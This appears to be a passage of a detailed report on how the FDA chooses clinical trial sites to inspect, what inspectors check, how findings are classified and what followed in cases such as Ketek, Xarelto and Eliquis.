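In 2018 the FDA's device centre was piloting a similar approach. Its staff had been choosing sites by looking through descriptive statistics, according to *FDA Pilots New Site Selection Process for Inspections of Device Facilities* (Mulero, 2018). The variables include a site's number of serious adverse events, which suggests that the "device facilities" in the title are trial sites and not factories. The pilot used software called BLISS, which tests each variable separately and then combines the results in one of two ways. Fisher's method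 adds up the logarithms of the p-values and calculates how often chance alone would produce such a total. A likelihood ratio test compares how well the data fit two models, one where the site differs from the others and one where it doesn't. For the site above with one extreme result, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of about 0.06, so the site would come much closer to being flagged than with the geometric mean.

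A statistical test doesn't depend on expert opinion about which attributes matter, and a sponsor can't influence it by guessing at weights. But it can only find sites that differ from the rest. If a flaw in the protocol let doctors at every site work out who was on the drug, no site would stand out. The tests also don't use complaints or past inspections, which CISST can include. These differences may help explain why SMART and CISST agreed only weakly when Hein and colleagues ran both on the same five applications.

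### Where reviewers' judgement comes in

CISST ranks trial sites, and according to the tool's privacy form, FDA employees use the data to choose which ones to inspect. Once they have chosen, the tool exports contact details to a separate system that starts the inspection.

There is also evidence that staff don't always use the tool. Hein and colleagues studied five applications submitted between 2013 and 2018, and the FDA had used CISST to choose sites for three of them. For the other two, staff must have used other methods, as all staff did before 2010.

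Reviewers can use their judgement to correct for what a score leaves out. A reviewer may know that the main result depends on a laboratory test that one site handled differently, or that a site with a strange result is also the only one in its country. Reviewers may also want to spread visits across trials, because the four highest-scoring sites could all belong to the same small trial, leaving the more important trial with no visits. But judgement is hard to check afterwards. If an inspector finds nothing at the third-ranked site, the FDA can't easily tell whether the ranking was wrong or whether a reviewer should have picked the fifth.

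Choosing sites by rank also limits what the FDA can infer about the sites it doesn't inspect. In 2010 its officials hoped to calculate how findings at a few sites might apply to the whole application, according to Wechsler. If the FDA picked sites at random, the average of the findings would be a fair estimate for the rest. When it picks the sites that look worst, two bad inspections out of four don't mean that half of all sites are bad. To estimate the share of bad sites, the FDA would need to know how much more likely a high-scoring site is to have problems than a low-scoring one.

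### Sites for bioequivalence studies

The FDA has been more open about how it chooses sites for bioequivalence studies. A separate team in the drug centre, the Collaboration, Risk Evaluation and Surveillance Team (CREST), assesses these sites. In Davila (2024), in *CREST Site Selection Model Overview*, a member of the team lists many of the factors it considers:

- whether the site is new, and when the FDA last inspected it and with what result
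- when the site did the studies that the FDA inspected, and of what type they were
- how complex the study is, and whether it used an unusual laboratory method
- complaints, for-cause inspection requests, and information from other regulators
- how many subjects left the study, and how many samples the laboratory analysed again
- a merger, a change of name, or an address in the report that doesn't match the site's website

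Some of these would be little help in a pivotal trial. Laboratories that do bioequivalence work take on many studies. In 2023 the team made more than 2,300 site assessments against an inventory of just over 1,000 sites worldwide, an average of about two per site. The FDA can therefore build up a detailed record of a typical site, which it can't do for a clinical investigator who runs only one study.

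CREST uses more than 30 factors, but Davila calls the approach qualitative and says quantitative tools are coming. The team recommends sites, then discusses them with reviewers and managers. The FDA has published many of the factors it uses for bioequivalence sites, but as of 2024 it had no formula for them. For pivotal trials it has a formula but has published only some of the factors.

### The factory model with a similar name

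CISST is easy to confuse with the drug centre's "Site Selection Model", which ranks factories, especially since Wechsler used that name for the trial-site tool in 2010 and Davila uses it for CREST's. The factory model dates from fiscal 2005 and helps the FDA schedule routine inspections of drug manufacturers. FDA's *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2018) lists the model's risk factors, including the time since the last inspection, past compliance, recalls, the number of patients exposed to a factory's products and how risky those products are. Congress wrote several of these factors into law.

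The FDA ranks all factories on one list and wants to inspect those with equal scores equally often, whatever they make. That requires scores that mean the same thing everywhere, and CISST's scores don't. The FDA also puts any factory it has never inspected on the list for inspection, regardless of score. No such rule could work for trial sites, because so many of their investigators are new to the agency.

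The FDA also discloses more about how it maintains the factory model. It reviews the factors and weights each year, tests whether the factors are related to inspection outcomes, and has asked academics to review the model. The manual describes these checks but does not give the weights. Nothing comparable seems to be public for CISST, so the factory model's checks are not evidence of how the FDA chooses trial sites.

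### Whether AI now helps choose the sites

The FDA has said since 2025 that AI helps it choose inspection targets, but it hasn't said that this includes the sites of pivotal trials. In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, a tool for its staff built on a large language model (the technology behind chatbots), and said it was already using Elsa to "identify high-priority inspection targets". It didn't explain in the announcement how Elsa did this or what kind of targets these were. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said in a video that the agency was using AI to help inspectors find "high-yield" targets, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

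A year later the FDA was also using AI to find places that need less scrutiny. In spring 2026 it began a pilot of one-day assessments, which are shorter than its usual inspections. Makary said the visits were for facilities "that our AI is identifying as low risk", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings* (2026). The pilot covers food and medical products as well as clinical research programmes, and the FDA had completed about 46 assessments by late April (FDA, 2026). The agency selects facilities by criteria such as product type, past inspection results and how they operate, and plans to use the findings to improve its risk models.

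If Elsa wrongly flags a clean site as a priority, the FDA wastes a visit. In the one-day pilot, if the AI wrongly marks a troubled site as low risk, the site gets a short visit that may miss the problem, although inspectors can extend it if they see something wrong. The FDA had published no procedure or detailed guidance for the pilot by mid-May 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA's One-Day Inspectional Assessments Pilot* (2026), and Makary has since resigned.

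The most direct evidence about whether the FDA uses AI to choose trial sites is very limited and predates Elsa. On the 2024 privacy form for the CDER Site Selection Tool, the FDA answered "Yes" when asked whether the system uses AI tools or technologies. The form doesn't explain further, so "AI" could mean a language model that reads inspection reports, a statistical classifier like those the FDA tested in its research with Hein and colleagues, or something simpler. The agency answered "No" on the equivalent form, also titled *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2024), for the tool it uses to choose ethics boards to inspect.

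According to Mondaq, the FDA's plans for foreign inspections include Phase 1 trials, the small early studies that first test a drug in people. The site-level dataset doesn't cover these trials, so staff choosing among their sites would lack most of the numbers that CISST ranks.

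## What inspectors check at a site and what their findings lead to

Once OSI has chosen the sites, it writes an assignment memo for each one and sends it to OII with background documents. Alfaro puts the average at two or three sites per protocol.

### The assignment and the notice

According to *Part II*, the planning chapter of the FDA's 2008 instructions for inspecting clinical investigators, the memo should give the investigator's name and address, the purpose of the inspection, any specific concerns and the date OSI needs the report. The background documents can include the protocol and tables of data. If the product is complex or the data look odd, OSI staff, the drug's reviewers and the inspector may hold a conference call first. For the invented site 017, the memo might list as concerns that 41 patients had only seven adverse events and that the sponsor left three placebo patients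 out of the efficacy population.

The inspector then usually contacts the site to agree on a date, confirm the address and make sure the right staff and records will be available. Foreign sites get earlier notice because the trip needs country clearance, according to FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025).

Advance notice gives a site time to retrieve charts from storage, but it also gives a dishonest site time to alter its records. Electronic systems often keep an audit trail, a log of who entered or changed each value and when, which inspectors can ask to see. Paper charts have no such log. The FDA can arrive unannounced if it thinks notice might affect an inspection, and it normally does so in for-cause inspections, which follow a complaint or a suspected problem.

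### The right to see the records

Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows FDA inspectors to enter establishments and to inspect and copy records. Congress clarified how this applies to research in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022. A site must give inspectors access to paper and electronic records of how it ran the study and what it found, to the computer systems that hold them, and to the relevant facilities and equipment. Inspectors must come at reasonable times and act in a reasonable manner, and the usual protections for trade secrets apply. Inspectors show credentials at both American and foreign sites, but they issue a notice of inspection, Form FDA 482, only at American ones.

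Refusing an inspection can end an investigator's research career. *An FDA Analysis of Inspected Entities After Receiving Official Action Indicated Letters* (Jung, Swann and colleagues, 2021) lists denying the FDA access to records among the violations that the agency can cite in an official letter. The FDA can also disqualify an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks its rules, which bars them from receiving experimental drugs. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prohibits refusing an inspection authorised by section 704, so the investigator could also be prosecuted.

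None of these penalties gets the FDA the records, though. The sponsor has to prove that its drug works, so if the FDA can't check a site's data, the sponsor may have to make its case without that data. The FDA's main study of inspection results, by McGuire and colleagues, excluded 150 assignments for reasons such as cancellation, incomplete information or refusal, so a site that turned inspectors away doesn't count as a bad result.

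### Comparing the listings with the source records

Inspectors can compare three versions of a value: the source record, the case report form that site staff filled in, and the data that the sponsor filed. If the source record and the form disagree, the error probably arose at the site. If they agree but the sponsor's data differ, the error probably arose in the sponsor's database. In an older version of its instructions, the FDA told inspectors to document and copy any records that showed such a discrepancy.

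The main checks are below, with examples of what a mismatch might mean.

| Check | What the sponsor filed | What the inspector reads at the site | What a mismatch might mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Everyone who consented | Signed and dated consent forms | Staff began tests before the patient had agreed |
| Eligibility | Whether each patient met each entry criterion | Medical records from before the trial | The patient did not have the disease |
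| Primary endpoint | Raw and calculated results | Rating device, diary, chart or laboratory report | A copying error, a late entry or an invented value |
| Adverse events | Every event, with opinions on its seriousness | Doctors' notes and laboratory reports | Staff left out a side effect |
| Drug accountability | The treatment each patient was assigned and received | Records of drug received, dispensed and returned | A patient got the wrong drug or dose, or none |

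An inspector who checks each entry in the listing against the chart can catch copying errors and invented results, but not omissions. To find an unreported adverse event, the inspector has to start from the chart and check that each event appears in the listing. Starting from the chart would be more useful at site 017, where about 70 expected adverse events are missing.

Drug accountability can reveal treatments that never happened. Suppose a site received 130 vials to treat 20 patients, who should each have had six infusions at one vial per infusion. The site should have used 120 vials and have 10 left. If 40 are left, about 30 of the infusions in the listings probably didn't take place. The sponsor's package doesn't list vials, so an inspector needs the site's own records to make this check.

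Inspectors also talk to staff and check that an ethics board approved the study. But they don't judge the science, and the FDA told them not to in its older instructions. So a badly designed trial can pass every inspection if its sites followed the protocol.

### How many patients' records

The FDA can set the number of records inspectors check separately for each site. Under its instructions, *Clinical Investigators and Sponsor-Investigators* (2008), OSI can send the inspector a sampling plan. The plan generally gives a minimum number of patients' records, relative to the number of patients in the study, and explains how to select them. The number should be high enough that the inspector would very probably find any problem at the site.

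The number of charts an inspector must read to find a serious fault depends mostly on how common such faults are. If an inspector picks n charts at random at a site with N patients, K of whom have a seriously faulty chart, the chance of missing all the faulty ones is C(N − K, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If four of the 41 charts at site 017 are faulty, reading 10 gives a 69 percent chance of finding at least one, and reading 18 gives a 91 percent chance. At a site with 200 patients and 20 faulty charts, about the same proportion, reading 21 is enough for a 90 percent chance, so a large site needs only slightly more reading than a small one. A single faulty chart is much harder to find, and at site 017 the inspector would have to read 37 of the 41 charts for a 90 percent chance of seeing it.

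These figures assume that the inspector recognises a faulty chart on reading it and has no advance indication of which charts to read. When the memo raises a specific concern, an inspector can do better than picking charts at random. At site 017, the obvious charts to read first are those of the three placebo patients whom the sponsor excluded.

### Form FDA 483 and the three classes

Inspectors should discuss problems with the site as they find them, or daily, when time permits. This gives staff a chance to find a missing document or explain an odd entry. At the closing meeting, an inspector who has found objectionable conditions can give the site's management a Form FDA 483, which lists them. The form isn't the agency's final judgement, and inspectors can raise points with staff that they leave off the form. The themes of the FDA's observations to clinical investigators in fiscal 2021 included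 departures from the protocol, poor case histories, poor drug records, faulty consent forms and late reports of adverse events.

A site has no legal duty to reply to an inspector's observations, but the FDA generally considers replies that arrive within 15 business days before it takes further action. The agency advises sites to answer each observation separately, say whether they agree, and attach evidence of corrections, such as training records. These corrections may prevent similar mistakes, but a site can't recreate a rating that nobody recorded at the time.

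The inspector then writes the Establishment Inspection Report, attaches copies of records as exhibits, and recommends one of three classes:

- **No Action Indicated (NAI):** the inspector found no objectionable conditions or practices.
- **Voluntary Action Indicated (VAI):** the inspector found some, but not serious enough for the FDA to take or recommend regulatory action.
- **Official Action Indicated (OAI):** the inspector found serious problems and recommends regulatory or administrative action.

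Inspectors usually recommend a classification of Voluntary Action Indicated (VAI) or Official Action Indicated (OAI) when they have issued a Form 483. The FDA publishes the final classification, and the site gets a copy of the inspection report once the agency closes the inspection.

### Why OSI sometimes changes the class

OSI decides the final classification after reading the report, the exhibits, the Form 483 and the site's reply. It first determines whether each observation was a violation, which can depend on the exact wording of the protocol. It then considers how the violation could have affected patients or the critical data, which depends on the drug. For example, McGuire and colleagues note that a site's failure to report an adverse event may matter more for a new drug than for an approved one whose side effects doctors already know.

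Sites that enroll patients who should not have been in a trial might also be classified differently depending on the harm that results. Enrolling a patient slightly over the maximum weight who comes to no harm is a minor matter. It would be more serious if a patient below the minimum weight suffered kidney damage in a trial of a drug with a narrow margin between a helpful and a harmful dose.

The table shows how often OSI changed the inspector's recommendation from 2017 to 2023. The cell counts are calculated from the totals and percentages that McGuire and colleagues report.

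| Inspector's recommendation | Final NAI | Final VAI | Final OAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAI (2,339) | 2,279 | 59 | 1 |
| VAI (471) | 21 | 450 | 0 |
| OAI (26) | 2 | 16 | 8 |

OSI upgraded 60 of the 2,810 inspections that it could have moved to a more serious class (2.1 percent) and downgraded 39 of the 497 that it could have moved to a milder one (7.8 percent). OSI and the inspectors agreed on most inspections, but OSI downgraded 18 of the inspectors' 26 OAI recommendations. It may have been right, since it knew more about the drug and had the site's reply, or it may have been too lenient. The figures can't settle this because both offices were judging the same evidence. They also can't show how often inspectors missed a problem, because OSI couldn't upgrade an inspection over something the inspector hadn't found.

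Some of the changes reflect the pandemic. OSI lowered 12.2 percent of VAI recommendations to NAI in 2020 and 10 percent in 2021, compared with at most 2.5 percent in any year from 2017 to 2019. In March 2020 the FDA had said that some protocol deviations would be unavoidable and that it would take the circumstances into account. A site's classification therefore depends partly on what the FDA thinks the site could reasonably have done.

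### Advice on the data

OSI writes a Clinical Inspection Summary advising the drug's reviewers on the data. This advice is separate from the inspection's class. In Alfaro's infusion trial, OSI classed the inspection as VAI but still recommended a sensitivity analysis, in which statisticians repeat the main analysis under different assumptions to see whether the result holds. They might, for example, leave out the whole site or only the doubtful ratings.

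In FDA's *Notification of Interested Parties When a Bioresearch Monitoring Inspection Is Classified* (2025), the agency's veterinary centre, which reviews animal drugs, explains why an inspection's class and the decision about the data don't always match. The class describes the conduct of the site or firm, while the decision about data concerns a particular study. A site that made one disastrous mistake and then fixed its procedures may get a VAI, but the fix doesn't repair the data it had already collected. Small problems at several places can also make a study's data unreliable, even if none of them deserves an OAI. The burden of proof differs too, because the centre needs evidence that a firm was responsible for a problem before it gives an OAI, whereas the sponsor has to show that its drug works. Doubt alone can therefore be enough to make data unusable. Sponsors of human drugs bear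 the same burden, so the reasoning should largely apply to human trials.

### What can follow

Leaving out one site's data usually changes little, unless the trial's result was close.

If a problem may extend beyond one site, OSI can question the sponsor, inspect more sites, or inspect the sponsor or its contractor. What inspectors find at one site can also change the plan for the next. OSI tells reviewers about potentially serious findings during the review. Inspections of companies follow a separate programme, FDA's *Sponsors and Contract Research Organizations* (2021). Inspecting the sponsor makes most sense when several sites have made the same mistake, because the cause may be the sponsor's instructions or poor monitoring, but each extra inspection may delay the decision.

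Reviewers can also reject data, from a single value to a whole study. If the remaining evidence doesn't show that the drug is safe and effective, the FDA can't approve it, and the sponsor may have to run another trial. The patients and doctors at every other site then share the consequences of one site's failure.

The FDA can also act against the people and companies responsible. After an OAI inspection, it usually sends one of three letters. An untitled letter cites violations that don't meet the threshold for a warning letter. A warning letter cites serious violations that the FDA thinks the recipient can correct. A Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceedings and Opportunity to Explain goes to investigators whom the agency suspects of repeated or deliberate violations or of submitting false information. The FDA has also listed injunctions, civil fines and prosecution among its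 options.

The FDA may apply its Application Integrity Policy to a company with a pattern of unreliable submissions. It can then put off its scientific review of the company's data until it has checked whether they are valid. Repeated carelessness can be enough, so the agency doesn't have to prove intent.

### What happened after OAI letters

Jung and colleagues followed up the 104 OAI letters that the drug centre sent between October 2010 and September 2015. Of these, 95 went to clinical investigators, seven to sponsors and two to sponsor-investigators (people who both start a trial and run it). Eighty of the letters followed for-cause inspections.

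By the end of 2018 the FDA had established what became of 90 of the clinical investigators, and 63 of them were no longer running trials that the drug centre regulates. Of those 63, eight had been through disqualification, 17 had retired or resigned, two had moved to a junior role in trials, one had died, and the other 35 gave no information about their plans.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the letters caused investigators to stop doing trials. Many investigators take part in only one trial anyway, so a good number of the 63 would probably have stopped without a letter. If the letters were the cause, one might expect more people to stop after a harsher one. More did stop after a warning letter (75 percent) than after the milder untitled letter (59 percent), but a gap that size could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

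The FDA inspected the 27 investigators who continued, and classed 16 inspections as NAI, 11 as VAI and none as OAI. Nine of the 11 VAI inspections found a milder form of the same kind of violation as before, and most of these involved departures from the protocol. The investigators who continued may also have been more careful to begin with, since they included nobody the FDA moved to disqualify.

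There are too few results for companies to conclude much from them. Of the four sponsors that the FDA followed up, two were still running trials, and both got an NAI. One of the two sponsor-investigators lost the right to receive experimental drugs, and the other continued and got a VAI. No contract research organisation received an OAI letter in those five years.

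## What inspections have shown about the data sponsors report

Most sites and companies pass the inspections that the FDA conducts during a drug review. Of the 2,836 review-based inspections that McGuire and colleagues studied, the FDA classified 81.2 percent as clean (NAI), 18.5 percent in the middle class (VAI) and 0.3 percent in the most serious class (OAI). Inspectors issued a Form 483, which lists objectionable observations, in 17.5 percent of the inspections.

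| Year | Inspections | Form 483 issued | Final NAI | Final VAI | Final OAI (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 527 | 23.5% | 74.8% | 25.2% | 0 |
| 2018 | 465 | 19.1% | 79.4% | 20.6% | 0 |
| 2019 | 461 | 19.5% | 78.3% | 21.5% | 1 |
| 2020 | 284 | 15.5% | 84.9% | 14.4% | 2 |
| 2021 | 350 | 18.3% | 80.6% | 18.9% | 2 |
| 2022 | 346 | 12.4% | 87.0% | 12.4% | 2 |
| 2023 | 403 | 10.4% | 87.8% | 11.7% | 2 |

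Eight of the nine OAI results went to clinical investigators and one to a sponsor. Inspectors had recommended only 26 OAI results, so the number would have been small even without OSI's downgrades. Foreign sites and firms did slightly better than American ones, with 84.5 percent receiving NAI against 79.8 percent. Contract research organisations did best, with 92 percent NAI and no OAI.

### Why inspectors issue fewer forms

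The share of inspections that ended with a Form 483 fell by more than half, from 124 of 527 in 2017 to 42 of 403 in 2023, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. McGuire and colleagues think it probably has several causes, and all those they name are improvements in how sites run trials. Electronic records and central monitoring, in which a sponsor watches incoming data from its own offices, let staff find and correct errors while a trial is running. The FDA also published harmonised international guidelines on good clinical practice in 2018, and training programmes followed. McGuire and colleagues say the link with electronic systems needs more research.

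GAO found that the inspection workforce has become less experienced, and newer inspectors may notice less. But FDA officials told GAO that the 2017 reorganisation gave the programme dedicated inspectors with more expertise in clinical research. They offered this as one possible reason why OAI results fell from 3–7 percent of clinical research inspections a year in fiscal 2012–2017 to 1–2 percent in fiscal 2018–2020. It isn't obvious why more expert inspectors would find fewer serious problems, unless their predecessors had been too harsh.

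Inspectors also have little incentive to recommend an OAI. Ten of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed said they had to gather extra evidence or hold several discussions to support one. Four said they also had only five days to finish the report, including a supervisor's review, instead of the usual 30. From fiscal 2012 to 2020, the drug centre downgraded nearly 60 percent of the OAI recommendations it received. These obstacles might make an inspector hesitate to recommend an OAI, but they explain the fall in Form 483s less well, because most of those forms lead only to a VAI.

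The mix of foreign and domestic inspections can't explain the low rate in 2020. Only 37 of that year's inspections were foreign, and because foreign inspections tend to find fewer problems, having fewer of them should have raised the rate.

More recent figures don't show the improvement continuing. FDA's agency-wide metrics cover clinical investigator inspections for all products, including medical devices and vaccines, and include for-cause visits.

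| Fiscal year | Clinical investigator inspections | NAI | VAI | OAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 544 | 429 (79%) | 110 (20%) | 5 (0.9%) |
| 2021 | 437 | 350 (80%) | 82 (19%) | 5 (1.1%) |
| 2022 | 504 | 408 (81%) | 87 (17%) | 9 (1.8%) |
| 2023 | 681 | 536 (79%) | 136 (20%) | 9 (1.3%) |
| 2024 | 609 | 484 (79%) | 110 (18%) | 15 (2.5%) |

The NAI share barely moved in five years. Form 483s are also more common in this wider group than in review-based drug inspections, where the rate was 10.4 percent in calendar 2023. FDA's *FY 2023 CI 483 Observation Trends* lists Form 483s at 142 of 693 clinical investigator inspections (20 percent), and its *FY 2024 CI 483 Observation Trends* at 156 of 692 (23 percent). The five-year series starts too late to test the decline between 2017 and 2020, but it gives no reason to think that trial sites in general have kept improving since.

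### Where the serious findings come from

McGuire and colleagues say their study found a tiny number of OAI results partly because it left out for-cause inspections, which produce most OAI results. The FDA makes for-cause visits when it already has some reason to expect trouble, and inspectors may look at several of a site's trials instead of one.

Totals for the whole programme fit this explanation. According to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *Compliance Challenges for Clinical Research Sites*, the FDA made about 5,600 BIMO inspections from fiscal 2019 to 2024 and classed about 1.7 percent of them, or roughly 95, as OAI. The nine OAI results in McGuire and colleagues' study all date from 2019 or later, so review-based drug inspections produced only about a tenth of the total. Not all of the other 86 or so were for-cause, because the 5,600 also include routine visits to places such as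 animal laboratories.

Sponsor-investigators stand out in the FDA's metrics, with an OAI at 12 of 52 inspections (23 percent) from fiscal 2020 to 2024. They have no separate company checking their work, which might explain the result. But the FDA doesn't say how many of those inspections followed complaints, and if most did, a high rate would be unsurprising.

Bioequivalence studies, which McGuire and colleagues also left out, have a worse record than pivotal trials. The FDA classed 19 percent of its inspections of these studies as VAI in fiscal 2020 and 46 percent in fiscal 2024. In 2025, according to RAPS, it told companies to repeat studies that Raptim Research, an Indian contract research organisation, had done for their drugs, because the data might be false. Yet the FDA classed only one bioequivalence inspection as OAI in fiscal 2024. Such serious classifications may be rare because,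 according to GAO, the regulations for these studies lacked some basic requirements, such as keeping records and following the protocol, so inspectors couldn't cite sites for failing to do these things.

### What the classes leave out

An inspection's class doesn't measure the error rate in a site's data, so the 81 percent isn't the share of sites with accurate data, and the 0.3 percent isn't the rate of fraud. The FDA doesn't publish the share of values that inspectors found to be wrong, and a site could have many harmless copying errors and still get an NAI. The site with the late ratings in Alfaro's infusion trial got a VAI, and a site with accurate results might get the same class for poor drug records.

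McGuire and colleagues also left out OSI's advice to reviewers on the data, which would be closer to what a reader wants to know. An NAI classification looks the same whether the inspector read 20 of a site's 200 charts or all of them.

An inspection's classification can also depend on who assigns it. In 2007 the health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, found that the FDA's centres and its field office classified inspections inconsistently. The inspector general also estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1 percent of clinical trial sites from fiscal 2000 to 2005, which is close to the share it now inspects in large applications.

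The FDA doesn't choose that 1 percent at random. If it succeeds in picking riskier sites, the 19 percent with a VAI or OAI overstates how common violations are elsewhere.

Some errors in trial data arise outside the sites. An FDA presentation published by the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2021) lists four places where errors can enter: the study's design, its conduct, the storage and management of data, and the statistical analysis. A site inspection mostly tests the conduct, so every inspected site in an application could be classified NAI even if the sponsor managed its database badly.

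### How often inspections affect an application

According to a widely repeated figure, problems with data delay about one drug application in twenty. The figure appears in FDAnews' *Data Integrity Issues in Clinical Trials Lead to Approval Delays* (2016), which reports a talk by Beverly Lorell, an adviser at the law firm King & Spalding. She was describing *Assessing Clinical Trial Quality* (2011), in which FDA officials Ann Meeker-O'Connell and Leslie Ball analysed the drug centre's applications.

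Meeker-O'Connell (2011) described the study's design and result in *CDER Perspective*, a set of slides for a conference that August. The two officials examined 104 applications, both for new drugs and for changes to approved ones, that OSI had reviewed from the first quarter of fiscal 2010 to the first quarter of fiscal 2011. That period covers up to 15 months, slightly more than the single year in the trade report. Significant concerns about data integrity affected five of the inspected applications, or 5 percent.

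The slides don't mention delays, and a concern could affect an application by leading reviewers to exclude a site's data, without necessarily delaying the decision. FDAnews reports that the analysis found a strong link between data problems and decisions to delay or refuse approval, so some or all of the five applications may have been delayed. Still, it is safer to say that one in 20 had significant data integrity concerns. Even that figure is imprecise because it is based on only five cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 percent.

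For two of the five applications, the concerns came entirely from processes inside the sponsor and its contractor, so inspecting more clinics would not have found them. FDAnews lists changing a database after the sponsor has locked it and learned who received which treatment as one of the problems most likely to delay approval, and the signs of such a change would be at the company. Meeker-O'Connell also noted that some errors persisted because sponsors monitored their trials poorly, although the root cause was in how they had designed and planned the studies. The industry's normal practice at the time was to check every value against the source records at the site, which is expensive and can't correct a badly written protocol.

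GAO reports a much higher figure from a preliminary FDA analysis. Of the brand-name drug applications that received inspections from fiscal 2015 to 2019, the drug centre's reviewers recommended some action on 21 percent before the final decision. The two figures probably differ because the 21 percent includes requests for more information from the sponsor, which wouldn't by themselves amount to a significant concern about integrity.

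These two figures are better evidence about the reported data than the inspection classes are. In the later years of the 21 percent analysis, the FDA classed almost no review-based inspections as Official Action Indicated (OAI). Reviewers therefore often wanted action on data from sites that the agency wasn't going to punish.

In a survey of FDA reviewers reported by the trade publication CenterWatch, 40 percent had encountered system-wide problems, such as poor electronic systems and database management, and 25 percent had found data that someone might have misrepresented. Twenty percent had seen problems at sites, such as high-enrolling ones that reported no adverse events and perfect efficacy, much like the invented site 017. These are shares of reviewers rather than trials, so a reviewer who has handled 30 applications counts after seeing just one such site.

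### Whether two inspections agree

The best evidence on whether a second team inspecting the same site would find the same problems comes from trials whose sponsors applied for approval in both the United States and Europe. In *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings*, Sellers, Mihaescu and colleagues (2022) identified 26 clinical investigators whom both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had inspected for the same trials, in applications that sponsors submitted from 2009 to 2015. They sorted each agency's findings into broad areas and left out subjects that only one agency covers, such as the validation of computer systems.

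For each area, Sellers and colleagues took the sites where at least one agency had a finding and calculated the share where both did. This agreement rate was 88 percent for compliance with the protocol (22 of 25 sites) and 68 percent for documentation (17 of 25).

The two agencies would often agree by chance, because nearly every site had findings in both areas, so these rates are less reassuring than they look. The FDA had protocol findings at 23 of the 26 sites and the EMA at 24. If the two sets of sites were unrelated, both agencies would have findings at about 23 × 24 / 26 = 21.2 sites, and at least one would at 25.8, for an agreement rate of 21.2 / 25.8 = 82 percent. The last column of the table gives this calculation for each area. The other numbers come from Sellers and colleagues' results.

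| Area | Both agencies | FDA only | EMA only | Neither | Agreement rate | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol compliance | 22 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 88% | 82% |
| Documentation | 17 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 68% | 64% |
| Protection of patients | 11 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 58% | 40% |
| Handling of the study drug | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 43% | 45% |

The agencies agreed clearly more often than expected by chance only on the protection of patients, which includes informed consent and ethical review, and even that result comes from a small sample. They agreed on the study drug no more often than expected by chance.

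The method also counts two different findings as agreement if they fall in the same category. If the FDA found an ineligible patient and the EMA found a missed blood test, the agencies would count as agreeing because both are protocol findings. The EMA recorded 320 findings at the 26 sites and the FDA recorded 170, so the agencies can't have found all the same things. Both agencies also inspected 23 sponsors and contract research organisations. At least one agency had a finding on the management of trials at 19 of these, and the two agreed at 17 of the 19 (89 percent), but this figure has the same weakness.

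Some of the disagreement doesn't reflect badly on either agency. At eight sites, only the EMA had a documentation finding, mainly because it applies some requirements that the FDA doesn't have or checks at the sponsor instead. At no site did only the FDA have one. Sellers and colleagues add that the inspectors may have read different patients' records, spent different amounts of time at a site, or had different training. The two agencies had been working together since 2009, so their inspections may not have been fully independent, which would tend to raise agreement.

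This is weak evidence that one inspection is enough to tell whether a site's data are right. It is a good measure of whether two agencies find problems in the same broad areas, but it can't show how often both missed something.

The findings are also far more frequent than the FDA's classes suggest. The FDA had a protocol finding at 88 percent of these 26 sites, while inspectors in McGuire and colleagues' study issued a Form 483 at only 17.5 percent. These 26 sites may have had unusually many problems, or their findings may include minor points that an inspector would mention in a report but leave off the form. Either way, a site with no Form 483 may still have had errors.

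### Three trials with serious problems

Telithromycin (Ketek) is an antibiotic for respiratory infections from Aventis, now part of Sanofi. FDA reviewers worried about liver damage, so the agency asked for a large safety study. In Study 3014, more than 1,800 doctors enrolled about 24,000 patients, who took either telithromycin or a standard antibiotic. David Ross, who had worked on the FDA's review of the drug, described what followed in *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (2007).

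Following its usual practice, the FDA sent an inspector to the doctor who had enrolled the most patients. She had reported more than 400, and the inspector found that she had invented some of them. She was later sentenced to 57 months in prison. Ann Marie Cisneros, who had monitored the site for Aventis's contractor, told Congress that the doctor had enrolled about 1 percent of the adults in her town. Inspectors went on to other sites that had enrolled many patients. The FDA inspected ten sites, about half of one percent of the total, and referred four of them for criminal investigation.

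FDA managers nevertheless presented the study to an advisory committee in January 2003 without telling its members about these problems, including the fraud that inspectors had found, and the committee recommended approval. The FDA then set the study aside and approved the drug in 2004, relying partly on safety reports from countries where it was already on sale. Reports of severe liver injury followed, and in 2007 the FDA withdrew two of the drug's three approved uses.

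Bayer and Johnson & Johnson tested their blood thinner rivaroxaban, sold as Xarelto, against enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, in four trials of patients who had a hip or knee replaced. The fourth, RECORD 4, had about 3,100 patients. Here the inspections themselves raised the suspicion. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, reports in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015) that eight of the 16 sites the FDA inspected had serious problems, including the systematic discarding of medical records.

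Because half of the sites it inspected were bad, the FDA had little basis for trusting the rest, and it treated the whole trial as unreliable. In May 2009 it declined to approve rivaroxaban and asked for more information. It approved the drug in July 2011, and the American prescribing information describes the other three trials but not RECORD 4. The sponsor could win approval without RECORD 4 because the other three trials had similar results.

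ARISTOTLE compared another blood thinner, apixaban (Eliquis), with warfarin in 18,201 patients with an irregular heartbeat. Bristol-Myers Squibb and Pfizer reported fewer strokes, less bleeding and 11 percent fewer deaths with apixaban. During the review, the FDA learned that a contractor's staff had altered records at a Chinese site shortly before an inspection, a risk the agency takes when it gives notice. Some patients may also have received the wrong pills. In June 2012 the FDA delayed approval and asked for more information on how the sponsor had managed and verified its data. It approved the drug that December.

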